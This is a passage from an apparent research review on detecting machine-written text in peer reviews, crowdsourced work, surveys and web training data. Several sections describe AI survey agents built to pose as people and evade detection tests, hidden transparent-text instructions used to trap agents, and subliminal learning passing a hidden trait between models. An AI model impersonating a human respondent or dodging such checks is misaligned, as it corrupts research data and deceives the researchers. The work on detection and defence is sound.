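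Much of that success came from wording. The score fell to 0.79 when the AI-written sentences were rewritten in a neutral style, and to 0.67 when each was reduced to a plain statement of its main point. Even 0.67 may overstate how well a detector can distinguish human points from AI ones without relying on wording. The human-written sentences were left unchanged, so a detector could still identify some of them by their unsimplified style.

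InsightShield also relied heavily on neighbouring sentences. Zou and colleagues replaced the neighbours with sentences from unrelated reviews. F1 stayed at about 0.93 when the replacements had the same source as the sentence being judged, but fell to 0.32 when they had a different source. The detector apparently tended to give nearby points the same label, which works when one contributor supplied most of the review. F1 was only 0.53 when the sentences on either side had different sources, and these are the passages where someone would most want to separate a reviewer's points from a model's.

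Human and AI points do seem to differ, at least in these reviews. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge what each point depended on. About 83% of the AI points were either generic to the field or already stated in the paper, compared with 40% of the human ones. Points that drew on outside knowledge, such as earlier research, made up 28% of the human points and under 3% of the AI ones. But the models had been given only the paper, so a reviewer who told a model to search the literature first might get points that look much more human by this measure.

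### Human readers

People also act as detectors, as the reviewers in Cox's report do. Evidence on whether they can identify machine writing is mixed, and experience seems to matter a lot.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, ran six experiments in which about 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions like those on job, lodging and dating sites. The participants could not tell which ones a model had written. They tended to take contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but these clues were unreliable.

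Experience in marking student work doesn't seem to be enough to spot AI text. The Cheat Sheet's *Human Graders Do Not Spot AI, Authentic Assessments Are No Shield* discusses a study by Kofinas, Tsay and Pike in which university markers failed to spot it. The researchers identified their human-written papers by low AI-probability scores, so they relied partly on the kind of software that human readers might be meant to replace.

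*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports much better results from human readers. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one of 300 non-fiction articles, which beat most of the detectors tested.

This is impressive, but few employers or universities could assign five experienced readers to each text, as this test did. The readers also had whole articles to work with, while a single reviewer looking at a rater's one-sentence explanation has far less evidence. Experienced readers also learn the writing patterns of the models they use, so their knowledge may go out of date when a new model appears.

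### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Controlled tests need texts with a known history, so researchers remove any whose origin they can't confirm. Dycke and colleagues collected 452 texts and discarded 90, mostly because someone had pasted in a long passage from outside the editor. They admit that this filter was stricter than necessary, and many of the pasted passages may not have come from AI. But the filter also removes the kind of text an employer checking for AI use cares about most, which is text from outside the official tools. Rajendhran and colleagues had their stories written in person because online workers might have used AI.

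The people in these tests also had little reason to hide their use of AI. Dycke and colleagues gave their participants a model and told them they could use it. Someone whose pay depends on appearing not to use AI may delegate different tasks, edit the results more carefully or use a model that no test has included. The text editor in the study also lacked the back-and-forth chat of products such as ChatGPT, and Dycke and colleagues acknowledge that this difference affects what people write.

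Even a small change in a detector's false positive rate can matter when few people use AI. If a chatbot wrote 200 of the 10,000 answers on a platform, Pangram 4 would flag about 195 of them and 29 human answers at the rates that Rajendhran and colleagues measured, so 87% of its flags would be right. The detector that Visokay and colleagues used had a false positive rate 4.5 times as high on real English-only web pages as on its test data. If Pangram's rate rose by the same factor, it would flag about 132 human answers, and only 60% of its flags would be right. The platform can't determine from the published benchmark which false positive rate applies to its own answers.

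The platform could measure the detector's false positive rate on its workers by having some of them write answers under supervision and running the detector on those answers. Measuring how much machine text the detector misses would be harder, because workers who secretly use a chatbot have no reason to hand over examples.

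## Field studies of paid human data work

To estimate how often paid workers use chatbots, researchers have had to look for traces of that use. They have logged keystrokes, counted pastes, trained detectors for a single task and, most recently, read workers' chat histories. Their estimates range from 1% to 84%, depending largely on the platform, the task and whether they counted workers or pieces of work.

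### From a third of summaries to 1% of submissions

The first measurement dates from June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them a dollar to condense a medical paper's abstract into about 100 words. General detectors performed poorly on such summaries, so the researchers trained their own on human-written summaries from an earlier study and ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. This detector labelled 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46%) as synthetic at its normal threshold and 15 (33%) at a much stricter one.

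Keystroke logs provided a partial check on the detector. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector labelled all five human. Most of the others contained pasted text, but it often came from the abstract itself. Among 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the abstract, the detector labelled ten synthetic, as expected if the text came from a chatbot. The sample was only 46 summaries, so the 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate is wide, from 20% to 45%. Veselovsky and colleagues also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a model.

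The same task gave a similar result on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. The follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), estimates that 33% to 35% of 161 summaries were synthetic.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) chose a more typical job, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy with multiple-choice and open questions. They ran it on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, accepting only US workers with approval rates above 98%. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI when asked at the end. Four of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%) met at least one of these criteria.

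The rules had to be fairly strict because people copy and paste for many reasons. Nearly a third of Xu and Malkin's participants did so at least once, and *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) mentions a Prolific pilot in which 45% tried to. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm that anyone they flagged had used AI, but the flagged answers looked different from the rest. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged across the survey's main versions named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153.

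The gap between the platforms is much too large to be chance. It probably has more to do with who holds the accounts than with how honest ordinary workers are. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together, while none of the Prolific participants did. Mechanical Turk also had problems with data quality long before chatbots, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* notes that Prolific and CloudResearch, another recruitment platform, offer better quality controls. (Some people who admitted using AI may just have been clicking at random. But dropping the admissions would remove only two of the 41.)

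Other keystroke evidence from Prolific is consistent with the lower figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% of its participants submitted text that they could not have typed into the form, despite measures to deter them. Other people may have written some of that text.

The best evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026). They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, along with records of 712,930 submissions those workers had made since December 2022. They matched the chats to the submissions by time and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer. ChatGPT had done so in 7,100 submissions (1.0%), but 68% of the workers had used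 it this way at least once.

The model's judgements agreed reasonably well with a human check of 100 submissions. Errors in them could not change the result much, because workers sent ChatGPT a message of any kind during only 1.8% of submissions. A bigger worry is that about three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories nobody collected. If they used those for studies as often as they used ChatGPT, the true rate could be about double. Weekly ChatGPT users probably use AI more than the average worker, which would inflate the measured rate, but people with something to hide may have declined to donate their histories.

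This lower estimate is compatible with the higher ones because Sehgal and colleagues covered every kind of study, whereas the others chose tasks with open questions, which make a chatbot more tempting. Sehgal and colleagues also found more AI help in longer and better-paid tasks. Contractors who train AI models by the hour may therefore use chatbots in well over 1% of their work, but none of these studies measured them.

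Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and leaving them out would reduce the rate from 1.0% to 0.4%. A platform would probably do better to look for patterns across a worker's whole record than to judge each answer separately, as the theory of pooled samples also suggests.

### What researchers do when they suspect AI

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. The rest may not have looked hard enough, since 60% of those with over five years' experience had noticed it. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Fourteen had noticed very similar answers from different workers, and 14 had found leftover formatting marks. Only five had used detection software.

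Speed is a poor sign of AI use. In the follow-up on Prolific, workers who admitted using a language model finished about 22% faster than the others. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, flagged participants took a median of ten minutes and the others took six, though that difference could be due to chance. Someone who finishes very quickly may be careless without using AI. That justifies excluding their answers, but not labelling them as machine-made.

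Interface text accidentally copied from a chatbot is much stronger evidence. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted text that included the words "Ask ChatGPT", which appear when someone selects text in ChatGPT's interface. The participant deleted those words before submitting, but the log had already recorded the paste.

Of the 44 researchers who found AI answers, 25 excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis and six kept them with no special treatment (some did more than one of these). Keeping them with a label seems the best policy where practical, because later users can then decide for themselves how to treat the answers. Seventeen researchers had rejected workers' submissions, while 13 had taken no action against workers.

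Rejection seems to be rare overall. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers paid for 99.6% of the submissions made with AI help, about the same as for those made without it. The paid submissions included all 60 AI-assisted ones in which a ban on AI was visible in the chat.

### Preventing AI use, and the cost to detection

The follow-up on Prolific also tested ways to discourage AI use. It assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the summarising task, combining different requests not to use AI with technical hurdles. Without any request or hurdle, an estimated 27.6% of summaries were synthetic. The share fell to 15.9% when the instructions directly asked workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy it. Only asking people to use their own words made little difference.

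Workers who received direct requests wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's keywords, a rough measure of quality. The researchers suggest that these workers may have avoided reusing the original wording in case it looked like AI.

Xu and Malkin added a page asking Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, and the number flagged for using it fell from 4 of 50 to none. The drop is encouraging but could be due to chance, because the numbers are small. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a language model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Almost 14% had no keystroke data, possibly because they had tampered with the program that recorded it.

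Blocking pastes also removes some of the best evidence of AI use, so Xu and Malkin recommend allowing copying and pasting, and logging both. This is sensible for anyone who has to label the data afterwards. Someone who wants less AI text but doesn't need to know which answers contain it may prefer to block pasting.

### Surveys with no human respondent

A program can also complete a whole survey without a person reading the questions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that answered as an invented person with a consistent background. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, questions designed to catch people who are not reading. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 61% of the researchers who had noticed AI use and taken precautions against it had used attention checks.

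Westwood showed that such a program is possible, but not that such programs are common. To estimate how many there are, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026). They kept five tests that almost all the people passed and many agents failed. The most effective checked for typing that was too fast or too even, or that had too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. Others used questions that are easy for a model but very hard for a person, or instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

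Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, with the other five between 9% and 20%. On Prolific, 12 of 200 people failed, which is close enough to the in-person rate that the difference could be chance. For Mechanical Turk, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an agent share of about 40%, assuming that the tests catch every agent. This is probably too high, because people working unsupervised are more likely to paste text or look up answers, which will make some of them fail.

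Agents built to evade detection could make the estimates too low. The tests caught every agent that outside experts designed without knowing the tests. An expert who knew the tests built an agent that evaded every test it attempted, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, for a survey that paid $1. At current prices, this should discourage fraud for money, but it may not deter someone willing to pay to influence a poll.

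Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific, a company that sells access to human participants. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspect that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were of poor quality, whereas real chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms that researchers actually use.

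Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test its detection tool. These are fair reasons to discount the exact figures. Still, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found few signs of agents on Prolific and many on Mechanical Turk, using tests they have described publicly.

Ordinary commercial agents are often easy to identify by asking. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told three browser agents to fill in their survey, 270 times in total. Google's Gemini never completed it. Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity's agent completed it 63 times and reported using AI in 61 of them. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude refused in all 30 runs and Perplexity's agent finished only 7 of 30. Such a request may work better on these agents than on people. However, Westwood's program concealed what it was because its instructions told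 it to act like a person.

### Detecting AI in ratings

More than half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included answers such as choices, ratings or numbers. Prolific's detector for AI help covers only open questions, so it would miss those answers.

A click on "B" looks the same whether the worker or a chatbot chose it. If 55% of people and 60% of chatbot runs prefer B in some comparison, the total variation distance between their answers is only 0.05. By the formula in the theory section, even the best possible detector would then be wrong 47.5% of the time.

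A worker's ratings can still be revealing when there are many of them. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, devised a method that needs neither a writing style nor a list of correct answers. It measures whether a worker agrees with other workers in ways that a language model's answers don't explain:

1. The company has a language model answer the same questions and groups the questions by the model's answer.
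2. Within each group, it calculates how often the worker's answer matches a colleague's answer to the same question.
3. It also calculates how often the worker's answer matches the colleague's answer to a different question in the group. Some matches will happen this way just because both people often give the same answer.
4. It subtracts one rate from the other and averages the results, giving more weight to the model's more common answers.

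score = match rate on the same question − match rate on different questions

Suppose the model calls 100 comments toxic. Two honest workers each call 60 of them toxic, and they agree on 80 of the 100. One worker's answer to one comment matches the other's answer to a different comment about 52% of the time. Their score is 0.80 minus 0.52, or about 0.28, which shows that both are responding to something in the comments that the model's label doesn't capture.

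A third worker might copy a chatbot that also calls all 100 comments toxic. This worker matches an honest colleague 60% of the time on the same comment and 60% on different comments, so the score is 0. Two workers who both copy the chatbot also score 0, because they always match each other, whether on the same comment or on different ones. Counting only their agreements on the same comment would make them look like the best workers on the platform.

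With more than two possible answers, the method must decide which pairs count as a match. If h and l are the two workers' answers and k is the model's, a pair counts when it occurs on the same question more often than chance would predict:

P(h, l | k) > P(h | k) × P(l | k)

On a five-point scale, a 3 and a 4 might therefore match.

The example assumes that the company's model and the worker's chatbot give identical answers. Even two runs of the same model can differ, though, so copied answers may still agree with each other slightly more than chance. Zhang, Pang and colleagues proved that the method works against any form of cheating if the company's model accounts for nearly all such agreement, but their tests on five models showed that a model usually doesn't account for that much.

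A weaker condition did hold when the company and the cheating workers used the same model. After allowing for the model's answers, people still agreed with each other more than copied answers agreed with people or with other copied answers. This condition is enough to catch workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. It may not catch someone who forms an opinion and then combines it with a chatbot's, which is close to what the rater in the opening example did.

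Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or usually gave the most common answer. The method's AUROC averaged 0.85 on comparisons of chatbot answers, while a version that ignored the model's answers scored 0.70. The full method scored 0.85 to 0.94 on labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments.

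Real cheats would probably be harder to find than the simulated ones. The simulated cheats who used GPT-4 copied it on every question, whereas most of the workers Sehgal and colleagues observed used ChatGPT only occasionally. Honest workers may also get low scores if few colleagues share their opinions or if their judgement always matches the model's. The method is therefore better for deciding whose work to examine than whom to dismiss, and a developer that wants minority opinions should be careful not to filter them out with it.

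### When annotators see an AI suggestion first

Some companies and researchers openly use a model to suggest labels and ask workers to check them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels, using 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. In the main part of the experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines. They chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and a label counted if at least three of five annotators chose it. Some annotators worked without AI suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

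Annotators who did not see GPT-4's suggested labels chose 40% of them. Those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the form presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI therefore did little to prevent the effect. The suggestions saved no time, but the annotators who saw them felt more confident.

GPT-4's suggestions changed the apparent ranking of personal motives for vaccination. When annotators worked alone, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common motive, with 4 excerpts. With the suggestions, it had 19 and tied for second most common.

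Whether these labels still count as human judgements depends on their use. The annotators read each excerpt, could reject any suggestion, and failed simple comprehension checks no more often than those working alone. This looks like meaningful human involvement by the standard that European data protection authorities apply to automated decisions. But the labels are not good evidence of what people think independently of the model. They are best recorded as mixed items, with a note of what the annotator saw and when.

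The suggestions may have improved some labels by reminding people of options they had overlooked. The experiment can't show whether they did, because the task has no agreed right answers. Whether the influence is welcome also depends on which of Coyne's roles the annotators are meant to fill.

The problem is clearest when developers use such labels to test the model that made the suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its answers were the same in both cases, so the increase came entirely from annotators' labels moving closer to them. The score for Meta's Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions instead.

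Agreement between annotators, a common check on quality, is also misleading here. The five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels when working alone, but 38% when the form had already highlighted them. Judged by agreement, the assisted labels would seem much more reliable.

A developer can avoid the circularity by having people label the test data before they see any suggestions. If that is too expensive, it can do this for a random sample and compare the results with the assisted labels to estimate how much the suggestions changed people's labels. Neither precaution helps if workers secretly consult the model under test. The model's score may then rise in the same way, and the developer will have no record of the suggestions that caused it.

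## Machine text in training data: effects, measured share and filters

Paid workers supply only a small part of a language model's training data. Most of it comes from the web, with no guarantee that a person wrote it. How much this should worry a developer depends on how machine text affects a model trained on it and how much of the data is machine text.

### Training on a model's own output

In the best-known experiments on model collapse, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on human text, trained the next model on text generated by the first, and repeated the cycle. According to the summary in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025), rare material disappears first, and after enough rounds the output narrows until it has little in common with the original human text. One cause is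 that each model is trained on only a limited sample of the previous model's output. The other is that no model fits its data perfectly, so it sometimes produces text that people would not write.

A simplified example shows how sampling alone can do this. Suppose a model uses some phrase in 1% of its texts, and the next model learns from 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the phrase, and then no later model will use it. If three of them contain it, the next model uses it in 3% of its texts. The frequency keeps changing at random with each model until it reaches 0% or 100%. Because the changes average out to zero, 99 out of 100 such phrases end up at 0%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) simulates processes of this kind, also with 100 samples per generation. Xu, He and Cheng prove in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) that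 the sample has to grow with each generation to prevent collapse.

The severity of the collapse depends heavily on how the models choose their words. Drayson and colleagues put two small models through nine rounds of training on synthetic text and measured their perplexity on human text, where lower is better. SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13 to 89 with beam search, which looks for the most probable text, but only from 13.4 to 14.8 when the model drew words at random according to their probabilities. Shumailov and colleagues had used beam search, which Drayson and colleagues consider unrealistic for open-ended writing.

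A more basic objection is that developers keep their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), confirmed that models collapse when each generation's output replaces the human data. When they added the output to the human data instead, models across a range of sizes and designs did not collapse.

The phrase example helps to explain why. Suppose the developer keeps 100 human texts and adds 100 synthetic ones each round. The newest batch is half of the pool, then a third, then a quarter. The variance it adds is proportional to the square of its share, and the sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … stays below 0.65. The phrase's frequency still drifts, but only by a limited amount. If each new batch replaces the old texts instead, every round adds the full amount of variance.

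### The debate in 2026

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and recommends keeping a high enough proportion of real data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar advice and adds that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile than relying on many. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, according to later analyses, severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be weaker in realistic training.

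Two theoretical results that can seem contradictory address different questions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examines whether errors keep building up over generations. It proves that collapse follows when synthetic data fully replaces real data, but finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof about whether a larger data set still makes a model better, which shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop the improvement. A model could therefore be stable over generations and still gain nothing from more data.

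*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) acknowledges that definitions of collapse vary, and counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. This seems the most useful definition for a developer deciding whether to pay for human data, because a model can perform much worse than it would have with natural data even if its performance never visibly declines.

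It is also unclear how far any of this applies to the web, which contains the output of many different models. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) call this an open question in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages, which is consistent with some narrowing.

If the optimistic side is right, a developer does not need a correct label on every document, as long as it is confident that a substantial part of the collection is human-written.

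### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Machine text can also carry something that nobody can see in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer containing anything except numbers and separators.
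3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists (10,000 of them in Nief and colleagues' tests).
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before, even though its training data never mentioned an animal. The teacher's instructions apparently slightly affect which numbers it picks. Nief and colleagues report that another group found the change in the student depends on the places where teacher and student would predict different numbers, and disappears if training skips those places.

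A filter for harmful or biased content would remove nothing from these lists. Only their origin indicates a problem, and the label "machine" is not specific enough. The developer would need to know which model produced the data and what instructions it had.

The effect needs fairly particular conditions. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models. Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by keeping a model's original weights fixed and learning a small adjustment to them. The adjustment's "rank" limits how complex it can be. Preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks, and not at all when the researchers retrained all the weights.

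The effect also depended on the test resembling the training. Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50% when the test used the same system prompt as the training (the standing instructions placed before a user's question). With no system prompt, the figure never exceeded about 13%. The effect did not appear for some animals, such as dolphins, or in Meta's Llama 3.1.

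Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, which seems fair for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so the LoRA explanation may not apply to those models. Web text seems unlikely to pass on traits this way, since it mixes text from many models and initial training changes all the weights. Developers have more reason to be careful when they train a model on the outputs of a closely related one.

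### How much text is machine-written

Several groups have tried to measure the share of machine text in data that developers might train on. Visokay and colleagues sampled Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training, as did the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* covers computer science preprints, and *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) covers biomedical papers.

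| Source | Sample | Method and assumed errors | Mixed texts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019–2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English; corrects for false positives and misses | Count as AI if generated or edited | 24% of pages in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | Open Pangram; no correction, though it flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT | Count as AI from a score of 0.2 out of 1 | 10% of pages in July 2026 |
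| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025; longest paragraph only | Pangram 3; no correction | Count as AI if AI-assisted | 35% of new pages by mid-2025 |
| *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* | Titles and abstracts, 100 papers a month | Pangram; no false positives on 2020–2022 papers; assumes no misses | Count as AI if "possibly AI" | 23% of ordinary papers and 43% of reviews in 2025 |
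| Holzwarth and colleagues | 1.2 million full papers, 2017–2025 | Word frequencies; assumes that human usage followed its 2018–2022 trend | Count as AI if any part shows AI help | 89% of papers in December 2025 |

The estimates in the first two rows are hard to reconcile. Both groups used the same archive and the same open version of Pangram, yet Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of English-only pages contain AI text, over three times Pew's 10%. AI text that the detector missed explains only a little of the gap. In benchmark tests, the detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text, and correcting for that rate would raise Pew's figure to roughly 13%.

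The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the detection threshold and in the text analysed. Pew Research Center's procedure flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the one used by Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of older English-only pages, so Pew's probably also missed more machine text. Pew also gave the detector each page's body text, which may include menus and notices, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and left out pages where it was shorter than 500 characters.

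Their own estimate for English rests mostly on one detector, because the second, Binoculars, was barely better than chance on web pages. For other languages, the main detector caught only 36% of machine text in tests on output from models of around 2023, so the correction has to multiply the small share it detects by nearly three.

Dolezal and colleagues' 35% is higher partly because it covers only new pages, while a crawl also includes years of older ones. Pew also got 35% when it looked only at pages published after ChatGPT's release. The match is encouraging but may be partly coincidence, since Pew's figure covers more than three years of pages and only 10% to 15% of pages have a date.

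A 2024 study by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, cited in *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025), found that over 5% of newly created Wikipedia articles contain passages probably written by AI. It used GPTZero and Binoculars, with thresholds set to flag 1% of older articles. The share of the whole encyclopedia would have been much lower, because the study measured new articles. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to 2026.

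### Estimating a share from word frequencies

The 89% for biomedical papers comes from a method that does not classify individual papers. Holzwarth and colleagues use 379 marker words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became much more common after ChatGPT's release. Call q the share of papers that contain a given word, p_human the share that would contain it if nobody used AI, p_LLM the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and β the share of papers that are AI-assisted. The correction formula from the theory section then applies, with the word serving as the detector:

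β = (q − p_human) ÷ (p_LLM − p_human)

The researchers estimate p_human, the share of abstracts that would contain a given word without AI help, by extending the trend from 2018–2022. They cannot observe p_LLM, the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word, so they set it to 1, the highest possible value. This gives the lowest possible value of β, the share of abstracts written with AI help. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%, so AI helped with at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts.

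Counting a single word gives a low estimate because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. The researchers therefore count papers that contain at least one word from a large set. Nearly every AI-assisted paper does, so p_LLM is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. This method gives estimates of 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

Some earlier studies reported only the surplus, q − p_human, which always underestimates the true share. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found a surplus of just over 12% of papers in 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 52% for full papers that year.

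Liang, Potts and colleagues (2025) instead measured p_LLM by having a model write sample text. The result then depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two such studies that estimated shares of 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts.

Small errors in p_human matter more when the word set is large. Suppose 98% of papers contain a word from the set and the trend predicts 90%. The estimated share of assisted papers is then 0.08 ÷ 0.10, or 80%. If people have picked up some of these words from chatbots, so that 94% of unassisted papers would now contain one, the true share is only 67%. Holzwarth and colleagues recognise this problem, and also note that some writers now avoid the marker words, which would bias the estimate downward.

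The choice of words can also inflate the result. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applied the same estimator to Korean and got 72% for 2026 when it chose the words on one half of the data and measured on the other, but 81% when it did both on the same half. Holzwarth and colleagues chose their words on the data they measured, though their simulation suggests that the error is under two percentage points with about 100,000 papers a year. Word lists also go out of date. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the words models favour change as developers update the models.

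The 89% estimate, if correct, includes papers with as little as one AI-edited paragraph, so it is not the share of biomedical text that machines wrote. In random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods. *GPT Editors, Not Authors* (2025) argues that almost all AI use in preprints is for editing or translation. A developer could not use the word-frequency result as a filter, because it does not show which papers had AI help.

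### Filtering by date or by source

The simplest filter is a cut-off date. If a page was in an archive before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a chatbot almost certainly did not write it. The archive's date is better evidence than the page's own date, which is usually missing and which the publisher can change.

A cut-off also excludes everything people have written since, including anything about later events. If 35% of dated pages from after the release contain AI text, the cut-off removes nearly two pages without AI text for every page with it. Some machine text is also much older than chatbots. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that automated programs produced over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese Wikipedias, and that one user generated over a million articles for the Egyptian Arabic edition.

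Those cases are also a reason for caution about the second kind of filter, which accepts only trusted sources. It does reduce the machine share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites, compared with 29.5% on .com. When they ranked sites by how many important sites link to them, the share was 11.6% in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 27.5% in the bottom group.

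But the top group contains only 2.7% of the pages. A developer who kept only that group would lose about 97% of the human pages, and more than a tenth of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. The lower groups include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, along with many personal sites. If the aim of collecting human text is to preserve rare material, this cutoff is a poor choice.

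### Filtering with a detector

A detector can in principle keep the rabbit breeder's text and remove the machine text. Visokay and colleagues' error rates give some idea of how well the open version of Pangram would do this. The table uses an assumed detection rate of 72.5% for both kinds of AI page.

| Per 1,000 pages | English only | English and another language |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages before filtering | 328 | 202 |
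| AI pages removed | 238 | 146 |
| Human pages removed | 30 | 227 |
| AI share afterwards | 12% | 9% |

The filter's trade-off looks acceptable on English-only pages, but on bilingual pages it removes more human pages than machine ones. The false positives cluster within sites, probably because the detector reacts to page templates, so a filter could remove most of a site that a person wrote. Pangram's commercial detector did far better, flagging only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but the company charges by the word, which would be expensive for billions of pages.

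Drayson and colleagues tested a gentler method that makes likely machine text rarer without removing it outright. Their detector gives each text i a probability q_i that a machine wrote it. The text's chance of selection for training is then:

weight of text i = (1 − q_i)^b ÷ the sum of (1 − q_j)^b over all texts j

A larger b more strongly favours texts that the detector rates as likely human. The researchers draw 1.5 times as many texts as the pool contains, using no text more than ten times. A human text that the detector mistakes for machine text is less likely to be drawn, but it may still be included.

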